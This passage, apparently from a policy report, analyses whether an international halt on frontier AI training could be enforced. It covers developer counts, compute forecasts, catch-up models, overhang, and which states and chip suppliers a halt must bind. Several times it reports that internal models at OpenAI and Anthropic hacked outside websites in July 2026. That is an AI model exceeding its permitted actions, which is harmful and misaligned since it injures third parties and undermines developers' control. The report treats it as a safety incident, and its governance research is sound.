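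A larger problem is that compute is a poor guide to ability. The list of 12 developers includes Aramco but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, because DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would bind both companies. It would also bind Alibaba, the Chinese start-up 01.AI and the Allen Institute, which brings the count to 17. The full number must be higher, since a training run of that size costs only about $1.6 million.

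No one has published a count of developers at such low thresholds, but the record for models is longer. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found five models above 10^23 FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, with another 94 that probably qualified. The confirmed count grew about 2.2-fold a year over four years.

### Developers close to the frontier

The group within a factor of ten of the largest run is much smaller. Six models on Epoch AI's list, including Grok-3, used at least a tenth of Grok-3's training compute. They came from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, the same five companies that led in total computation at the end of the year.

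This group has also grown slowly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the number of notable models above a tenth of the largest run had grown by 11 percent a year since 2010. The trend is weak, and in the median year there were only three such models. No comparable series exists for developers, but their number has probably grown no faster.

Counting by capability brings in more companies, especially Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, while the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, so counting every developer within a year of the frontier usually includes several Chinese companies, but at times would have included none.

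At least eight developers appear to be within a year of the frontier in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Moonshot, Amazon, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are within about a year of them, based on the delays given earlier.

The upper figure of 15 is less certain. *The Dark Pool*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI, counts nine Chinese companies that released frontier or near-frontier models in April 2026. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI gives 15. Fortune (2026) reports that six Chinese companies, including Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, had models among the ten most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-July, but usage reflects price as well as ability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens in China. Some of those dozens may be more than a year behind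 the frontier, but the turnover would make it hard to write a treaty that names the companies it binds.

The number of companies that have made voluntary safety commitments is a rough check on the count from Epoch AI's list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 16 companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published safety policies. The two totals are similar partly by coincidence, because the signatories include companies such as Naver and Cohere that have no model on that list, and DeepSeek was not among the original 16.

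In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, only Google and Anthropic had clearly matched OpenAI's model, with Inflection and Mistral close behind. That made three to five developers, compared with eight to 15 now, so the number has grown 1.2- to 1.8-fold a year. Both counts involve judgment, so the data support modest growth but not a precise rate.

### Forecasts of the number of models

The most detailed forecasts are for the number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning project the total computation used for training each year, then divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). The number added each year keeps growing, because rising training budgets put more models above a fixed threshold.

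If the threshold is instead set relative to the largest training run to date, the number of models above it is forecast to stay almost constant. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run from 2025 to 2028. The forecast count stays steady because more computation increases the size of the largest model as well as the typical large model.

Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later, in May 2025, but started from the largest training run. It assumed that the compute used by the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, as investment rose about threefold, chips improved and runs got longer. It then drew each year's models from the historical spread of sizes. The median forecast was ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Less favorable assumptions about investment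 and competition gave 10 models by 2027, while more favorable ones gave 80.

The forecasts for 10^25 FLOP look reasonable so far. To reach Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models at the end of 2028, the count would have to grow 1.6-fold a year from 33 in mid-2025. The ends of their interval imply 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold growth a year. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months, which is at least as fast as the median forecast.

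Far fewer models are publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than were forecast. In the data described here, only Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 have published estimates above that level. If the largest training runs had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, they would have reached four times the size of Grok 4 by February 2026, yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run months later. One reason is that developers used their computation differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI chose a smaller run.

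Secrecy probably explains part of the shortfall too. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, so the largest companies had the chips to keep up with the forecast. Until they disclose more, nobody can tell whether there are fewer models above 10^26 or only fewer known ones. Kumar and Manning's figure for models near the frontier also looks high compared with the six on Epoch AI's list, though several models without compute estimates might qualify.

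These forecasts are less alarming when expressed as numbers of developers rather than models. The list had 2.75 models per developer in mid-2025, about twice the ratio at the end of 2023. At the mid-2025 ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, or from 30 if the ratio doubled again.

CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), by Paul Scharre, projected only the size of the largest training runs. It estimated that frontier models could use about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or about 2×10^28 FLOP, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4 came out just over two years after GPT-4 and used 24 times as much compute. Growth at that pace would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. If no model had exceeded Grok 4's compute by mid-2026, the average pace since GPT-4 would be slower, but would still reach that level in about 2030. Scharre's projection therefore remains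 plausible at either pace.

Scharre also expected better algorithms to turn the thousandfold increase into a millionfold increase in effective compute. This half of the projection is more doubtful, since the additional factor of 1,000 would take seven years at Ho and colleagues' central rate (*a* = 2.7) but 17 years at *a* = 1.5.

### A simple model of entry

The argument that a halt would be unenforceable concerns how many actors can reach a fixed level of ability. None of these counts measures that number directly, but a simple model can estimate how fast it grows.

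Budgets are very unequal. A few companies can spend billions of dollars on a training run, and many more can spend millions. Suppose the number of actors with a budget above x dollars is

N(x) = C·x^(−α)

Here C is a constant, and α describes how quickly the number of actors rises as the required budget falls. With α = 0.7, a tenfold drop in cost multiplies the number of actors by about five, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5.

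A fixed level of ability costs K0/(a·h)^t after t years. If every budget also grows by a factor b each year, an actor can afford that level when its original budget was at least K0/(a·h·b)^t. Putting this into the first equation gives

N(t) = N0·(a·h·b)^(αt)

where N0 is the number of actors that can afford the level today. With a·h = 4, constant budgets (b = 1) and α = 0.7, the number grows by 4^0.7, or about 2.6-fold, each year. Ten actors become 26 after one year, 70 after two and 184 after three.

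For the moving frontier, the cost rises. If it grows by a factor g each year, then

N(t) = N0·(b/g)^(αt)

When budgets grow as fast as the cost of the frontier, b/g equals 1 and the number of actors stays the same. Kumar and Manning found this pattern for models near the largest run. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, AI development budgets have grown two- to threefold a year, and the estimates of g given earlier run from 2.4 to 3.5. With α = 0.7, these ranges mean the number of actors could fall by up to about a third a year or rise by up to about a sixth.

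The third case is a fixed compute cap. Better algorithms do not make a run of 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so *a* drops out of the formula and the number of developers able to exceed the cap grows by a factor of (h·b)^α a year. The table compares the cases, using *h* = 1.35.

| Case | Yearly growth, α = 0.5 | Yearly growth, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability, constant budgets, a·h = 4 | 2.0-fold | 2.6-fold |
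| Fixed ability, budgets growing 2.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Fixed compute, budgets growing 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Moving frontier, cost and budgets both growing 2.5-fold | None | None |
| Fixed ability during a halt, constant budgets, a = 1.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

The value of α is uncertain, but Epoch AI's list allows a rough estimate. If developers pay similar prices for computation, a run ten times larger needs ten times the budget. The list has 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, so α is about log₁₀(12/2), or 0.78. One more developer above the higher threshold would reduce the estimate to 0.60.

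Kumar and Manning forecast that in 2026 about seven models will be within a factor of three of the largest run, 15 within a factor of ten and 22 within a factor of 30. These numbers imply an α of about 0.7 near the top and 0.3 further down. The lower value may partly reflect small models that databases miss, but it is still a reason not to extend the formula far below the frontier.

For a fixed amount of compute, the model's 2.3-fold growth is close to the 2.5-fold growth in developers above 10^25 FLOP. This only weakly supports the model, because α comes from the same list as the developer count. There is even less evidence for a fixed level of ability. One developer had reached GPT-4's level in March 2023, and three to five had a year later. This is consistent with roughly three- to fivefold growth a year while budgets were growing, but one year of growth from a single company is weak evidence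 about later years.

### Why the model can mislead

Many organizations that could pay for a large training run never start one. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million. Even if the whole program cost four to ten times as much, far more than 12 companies and governments could afford it. The formula therefore works only if N0 is the number of organizations that actually enter, and it then assumes that the share choosing to enter stays constant as the cost falls.

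Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest belongs to companies that could attempt frontier training but instead rent their chips to others or use them for other products.

Open-weight models give such companies even less reason to pre-train their own. The maker of Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Fortune. As more companies do this, the number able to train a strong model can rise while the number that do so barely changes. A halt would have to legally bind every company with that ability, but inspectors could concentrate on the few that also have a motive. A halt might also give some governments a motive, since one that is content to buy American or Chinese models today could start its own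 program if suppliers were no longer allowed to improve them.

The model also leaves out barriers other than money, such as rationed chips and secret methods, which lower the number of entrants at any given cost. If export controls loosened or a leading developer published its methods, the number of entrants could jump above the model's smooth curve.

Budgets also grow at different rates. If followers' budgets grow more slowly than the leaders', the group near the frontier shrinks even as more developers pass any fixed level.

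The number of actors a halt must bind depends heavily on the growth rate. Twelve capable actors would become about 220 in three years if their number grew 2.6-fold a year. If budgets stayed constant, they would become about 53 with a halt that slowed algorithmic progress to *a* = 1.5, and about 28 with one that also stopped chips from improving. These are counts of actors able to pay, so the number that would try should be smaller.

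## Whether the spread of weaker models undermines a halt

A halt forbids only models beyond its cap, so it would not have to stop all of the eight to 15 developers within about a year of the frontier. If the cap were set at the level of the best model of December 2026, Z.ai or Amazon would be allowed to go on training, selling and giving away slightly weaker models. Enforcers would have to restrain only the developers able to exceed the cap, which at first might be just OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

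This defense works only if the cap is near the frontier. At least 17 developers have already trained models with more than the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow, so it would restrict most near-frontier developers as soon as it took effect.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy aimed at the frontier has to track only the few developers who can afford the largest training runs, while one aimed at a fixed level of capability has to track more people every year because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. A halt starts with a frontier target, but once the frontier stops moving, the cap is a fixed level that developers behind the frontier can approach.

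### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It expects China to need longer than that, about a year, to catch a halted United States, because Chinese developers distill American models and use American methods, and the United States would no longer supply new models or methods.

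Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reasoning into a formula. Suppose the follower's own research moves it forward by r each month, and copying closes a fraction d of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + d·G/r)

months. Copying helps most while the gap is wide and fades as it narrows, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. With no copying, a six-month lead lasts six months. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, the same lead lasts 12. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying delays the follower by another 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3.

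Gan chose the parameters to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so Gan's model shows how a lead could grow but is not evidence that it would. OpenAI's attempts to hide its models' reasoning may provide better evidence. If Chinese developers depend on copying as heavily as Gan assumes, they should fall further behind as American companies protect their models better.

### A leader and two followers

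Suppose a leader's best model is at a capability cap, follower A is one year behind and follower B is two years behind. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve 2.7-fold a year, A needs 5 × 2.7, or 13.5, times as much effective compute as it uses now to reach the cap, and B needs about 182 times as much.

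The table shows which developers could exceed the cap, including any that have only reached it. In the second row, the followers close the gap at half the normal speed, the same ratio as in Gan's main example, because they have no new models to copy.

| Conditions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue at the old pace | Leader, A | All three | All three |
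| The same, but followers have less to copy | Leader | Leader, A | All three |
| Training compute frozen, *a* = 2.7 | Leader | Leader | Leader, A |
| Training compute frozen, *a* = 1.5 | Leader | Leader | Leader |

If progress continues, the halt soon has to restrain developers it could ignore at the start. At the old pace, most of the eight to 15 developers now near the frontier would reach the cap within about a year. If the halt also restrains chips and research, A takes 6.4 years to reach the cap and B takes nearly 13. Restraining research alone delays them much less. With *a* at 1.5 and training compute still growing fivefold a year, A reaches the cap after 1.3 years and B after 2.6.

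The frozen rows rest on the optimistic assumption that followers cannot find more chips for training. A follower that increased its training chips fivefold by taking chips from serving customers would close most of a one-year gap at once. Even with *a* at 1.5, A would then reach the cap in about two and a half years.

Under a cap on training compute, better algorithms don't bring anyone closer to exceeding the limit. A needs five times its present computation to match the leader's last training run, and B needs 25 times. But if *a* stays at 2.7 for four years, a permitted run would achieve as much as a run 53 times as large would have at the start, so followers could pass the leader's old level without breaking the rule. A limit on chips is closest to the frozen rows, provided it stops new supply as well as recording who owns existing chips.

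### Weaker models as research assistants

A model below the cap could do AI research that helps its owner build one above it. *The Closing Window* therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it could do little damage itself. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If many people had copies of a model that could automate AI research, governments would have to monitor the machines that run models as well as those that train them.

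A capability cap can avoid this if it is set below the level at which models automate research, as Scher and colleagues want. A cap on training compute doesn't restrict the research that finished models do. A limit on chips allows the research but restricts how many copies of a model can work on it and how many experiments they can run.

How much protection scarce chips give is disputed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and derive that its growth must be proportional to the growth in computation. If so, restricting chips would slow AI progress even with capable AI research agents. But their model rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve software without more computation, the case that most worries supporters of a halt.

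*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check a ban on frontier AI research. It identifies three factors: researchers need computation to test their ideas, few people can advance the frontier, and AI is likely to automate the work. Widely available AI research agents would make the shortage of experts less of an obstacle, but their owners would still need chips.

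A similar disagreement arose in a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that limiting large data centers would not be enough if researchers could still publish, because someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another thought a small laboratory was unlikely to do this, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 88 percent, but it is based on past discoveries by people.

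Repeating Epoch AI's experiment on automated research with each new generation of models would show whether agents with few chips can match the best human methods. The results would help settle whether the spread of weaker models undermines a halt.

### Whether leaders will stop while rivals approach

Followers could also undermine a halt by making the leaders unwilling to join it. Anthropic argues in a 2026 paper on competition with China that democracies must lead in AI and that America should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to stop alone.

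A leading developer may still agree to stop if others do too. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Both supported a coordinated slowdown, but neither adopted a formal pause. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of development. The two companies paused while rivals were only months behind, but a short pause to repair safeguards is weak evidence about whether they would accept a halt lasting years.

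A leader that can't bind its rivals could use its lead to work on safety. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which a country two years ahead stops on the verge of dangerous AI and resumes just before its rival catches up. To do this well, the country would have to know how close it was to dangerous AI and how long its lead would last. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, the United States could pause for about a year.

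An agreement that binds the followers too would remove that deadline, but each party would have to trust that the others had stopped. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of defecting. *We're Not Ready* warns that if rules depend on developers' honesty, cautious people may leave the field to reckless ones.

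Gan models how much monitoring would deter cheating on a joint pause. In the main example, a follower that secretly resumes work on the first day needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more computing power to close the same gap in ability. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

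Those dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months. Global AI computing capacity has recently grown more slowly, about 2.6-fold a year, so the time to respond would probably shrink more slowly too. In the model, close followers matter even if they obey the rule, because a rival six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

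Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice so that they can stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. Four months is roughly how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. The recommendation assumes that a run at the cap requires such a data center. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a country could finish the run before the notice period ended, using several hundred chips it already had.

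Suspicion would be hardest to dispel under a capability cap, because a country can't easily inspect what a rival's secret model can do. Inspectors can check a compute cap at known data centers, but countries would still have less time to respond as chips accumulate. In Gan's model, stopping chip production would remove the cause of that decline. Trial inspections would be better evidence than leaders' statements of whether they will accept a halt, because allowing inspections requires them to give something up.

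### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a halt

According to the forum post *Cruxes for overhang*, compute overhang (the unused capacity that builds up during a halt) would cause rapid progress only if someone evaded the halt or lifted it suddenly. Developers would also have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. If they instead resumed at the old rate, a two-year pause would delay progress by two years and cause no jump.

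Past technologies provide little guidance. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, found no examples. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, there is probably no close historical parallel, so Heninger's result may mean only that nobody has halted a comparable technology.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, another forum post, points out that critics often don't say whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. A commenter on that post estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation, assuming three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. Epoch AI measured performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, which would give a gain of only 3.3-fold over three years.

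Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes a stronger case by also counting growth in the number of chips. It criticizes the plan in *AI 2040*, which would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centers. Forethought expects total computation to grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day.

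These results depend heavily on both assumptions. If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would increase about 18-fold in three years, and the year would shrink to seven weeks. Under Gan's assumption of a weaker link, in which research speeds up with the square root of computation, the year would shrink to about three months. Companies could narrow this range by giving similar research teams different amounts of computation and comparing their progress.

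A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that a compute cap might push laboratories to find more efficient methods that also work at larger scale. The post's author doubted this because laboratories already look for such methods. DeepSeek's work with restricted chips gives the suggestion some support, but most of the techniques DeepSeek used came from elsewhere.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends building more chips during a coordinated slowdown but considers the collapse of the deal a bigger risk than a secret project. The proposed remedy, summarized in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to destroy chips made after the agreement if the deal collapses. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centers, or both could build in third countries where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Destroying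 the chips would not remove ideas discovered in the meantime.

The overhang is largest under a cap on training compute or capability that lets chip production continue. If a halt also stopped production, the overhang would come mainly from new ideas, which after four years would be equivalent to about five times as much computation if *a* were 1.5. The spread of weaker models makes a sudden end to either kind of halt more dangerous. If followers had reached the cap by then, many developers would start from the same level, and the former leaders would no longer have a lead that gave them time to be cautious.

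### Misuse and adaptation buffers

The spread of weaker models can be dangerous even while a halt works as intended. A criminal does not need the best model in the world to attack a hospital's computers, and could use a downloaded one without anyone breaching a cap. Supporters of a halt mainly want to prevent a different danger, the creation of a system that humans cannot control.

Toner's essay is about misuse. Keeping a dangerous ability away from every criminal and terrorist is a fixed-capability target. Toner compares it to controlling nuclear bombs in a world where they needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also notes that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. The need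 for chips similarly constrains large training runs, but it constrains running a small model much less.

Toner would instead use what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between a dangerous ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Governments and companies could use this time to help power and water companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Short delays in releasing models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of which abilities are coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier urged a similar approach, partly because controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

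The buffers may be too short for defenders to prepare. Toner wrote that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years, and by 2026 that delay may have been only about a year. Rebuilding the security of hospitals and power grids could take longer. Toner accepts that AI might progress too fast for the strategy of using this time to prepare to work. Researchers could measure how much preparation helps by comparing the harm from AI-assisted attacks on organizations that used the warning period with the harm to those that did not.

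A halt would give defenders more time, because abilities beyond the cap would not appear while the halt lasted, but abilities below the cap would continue to spread. Whoever sets the cap should therefore assume that almost anyone may eventually have a model at that level.

Defenses prepared in this way may not work against a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less confident that people could adapt to that threat, since they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Scher and colleagues go further, expecting superintelligence to produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, perhaps of a kind nobody has yet imagined.

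An adaptation buffer helps when defenders have a better model than attackers, or at least see the danger before attackers can use it. But if the frontier model is itself the threat, defenders have no stronger system, and the danger begins before the model spreads. For example, the models that hacked outside websites in July 2026 were internal models at the leading companies.

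## Which states a halt would have to bind

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models hacked outside websites in July 2026, are both American, so one government has authority over both. An international halt would rely on that kind of authority, since each state that signed would apply the agreement to the firms on its territory. People who argue that a halt becomes unenforceable count firms, but negotiators need to know how many states have to sign.

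### How a state binds its firms

A government that has agreed to a halt can require a license for large training runs, prosecute firms that train without one, and refuse permission to export chips. It can also regulate some activity abroad. The American rule of November 2026 restricts what sellers may supply to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to give the government data wherever it is stored, so a firm that moves its servers abroad remains subject to its home government's laws.

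If 50 new AI companies open in California, the United States needs more inspectors, but nobody has to renegotiate the treaty. The number of firms can therefore grow without increasing the number of states a halt must bind.

The number of states a halt would have to bind has grown if the cap is set at 10^25 FLOP, but has barely changed if it is set near the frontier. At the end of 2023, the three developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP were all American. By mid-2025, the list had 12 developers from four countries, so the numbers of developers and countries had both quadrupled. The three to five developers at GPT-4's level in March 2024 came from the United States and perhaps France. The eight to 15 developers within a year of the frontier in December 2026 all come from the United States and China.

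A state that agrees to a halt may still fail to stop its firms. It may enforce the rule badly, as happened when chips were smuggled past export controls. A firm may also move to a country that has not signed. Its researchers can move in a day, but moving a data center takes far longer, and the home government can stop the chips at the border. The firm would then have to rent or buy computing power in its new country, so a halt needs the agreement of countries with a lot of computing power, even if they have no leading developer today.

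The third possibility is that the government itself cheats. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the United States, China and Russia have long run supercomputing programs. In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* data, private owners held about 85 percent of AI supercomputer capacity in 2025, so a government that wanted a frontier program quickly would probably have to take over or rent private machines, which would make the program harder to hide. A government that only wanted to exceed a low cap would not need private machines, because about 90 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year.

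### States by role

The states that matter to a halt have different roles, and the number in each role varies widely.

| Role | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Home of a developer within about a year of the frontier | 2 | United States, China |
| Home of a developer that had trained above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 | 4 | The same two, France, Saudi Arabia |
| Essential supplier to the main chip industry | 6 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan, Germany |
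| Host of public cloud data centers that can train AI | 24 | Includes most of the above |
| Host of public cloud data centers with any AI chips | 33 | The same 24 and nine others |

The last two rows come from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), which surveyed nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. The survey found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers), 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. It leaves out private and government data centers, so the true number of host countries is probably higher.

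Most of those hosts have little computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. China's share in the same data was about 40 percent at the start of 2022, though the researchers suspect that gaps in their records exaggerated it. Stanford's AI research institute (Stanford HAI 2026) counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all the estimated training computation for frontier models to the United States and China.

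A country that hosts a data center may also have to share control of it with other governments. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the country where the hardware stands, the nationality of the company that owns it and the nationality of the company that supplied the chips. In Indonesia, for example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all operate or have announced cloud regions, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Indonesia could order those data centers to stop a training run, and the United States could order the companies to do the same. Almost all the chips come from American designers or from Huawei, so a halt could bind many of the 33 host countries' data centers through the American and Chinese governments. The hosts might resent this, though, and some would try to buy hardware that neither government controlled.

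The supplier row is the most useful to an enforcer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why governments can control computation more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, regulators can count chips, and few companies make them. The industry depends on Nvidia, TSMC in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands. It also depends on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese firms supply other equipment and chemicals. No country has the whole chain, and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization in London, concludes that no country, including the United States, can claim to be self-sufficient in AI.

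Because China claims Taiwan and most governments do not recognize it as a state, Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member, which is a partial precedent for including it in another way.

### Chinese chip production

The supply chain gives an enforcer power over any country that depends on it, but China depends on it less each year. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed (Epoch AI). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

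This industry is still small compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimate's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

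Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. About a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, chip speed becomes the tighter limit. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip to do so is due in 2030.

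A halt has to keep China from exceeding a fixed cap, so the absolute numbers matter more here than the gap with Nvidia, which matters in a race. At 35 percent of peak speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 19 days. Even 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 230,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in about ten weeks. Huawei's less mature software would make both runs slower. Huawei's existing data center at Horinger, also at 35 percent of peak speed, could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in about eight hours.

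Outsiders could still hurt Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a study that found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. But an authority that controlled Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could not completely stop Huawei from making chips, so a halt on frontier AI would need China's consent. Chip controls retain more force over everyone else, because Huawei can't fill the orders of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and has few chips to spare for a third country that the other suppliers had cut off.

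### National programs elsewhere

Many governments now want AI systems and data centers under their own control, a goal usually called sovereign AI. But the hardware is almost always foreign. Stanford HAI surveyed the sovereignty products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to these governments and found that the products often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

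South Korea has the strongest position outside the United States, China and Taiwan. It makes memory that Nvidia needs, and Samsung also fabricates advanced processors. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four of the country's companies. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. Without Nvidia, South Korea might still reach a level somewhat behind the frontier, using chips designed by Korean start-ups and made by Samsung. But Samsung would need ASML's machines, so South Korea could not do this against the wishes of the Netherlands and the United States.

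Japan once led the world in supercomputing, and it supplies much of the chip industry's equipment. Rapidus, a government-backed company, is trying to bring advanced chip fabrication back to the country, also using ASML's machines. France has Mistral, one of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, and plenty of nuclear electricity, but no factory that can make leading AI chips.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and the United States allows them to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 it authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. These programs are easy to restrain for as long as they need more chips, because the American government can refuse the next license. India's national AI program had gathered about 38,000 chips for researchers and start-ups by late 2025. If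 all of them were H100s, they would need more than a year to perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

None of these five could reach the current frontier without foreign chips, and none is likely to by 2030, so a halt with a cap near the frontier can bind them through their suppliers. A low cap is harder to enforce this way because suppliers can't take back chips they have already delivered, and India's 38,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a day. A halt at that level needs the agreement of every country with a modest number of chips, or some means of controlling the chips those countries already have.

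### States that could and states that would

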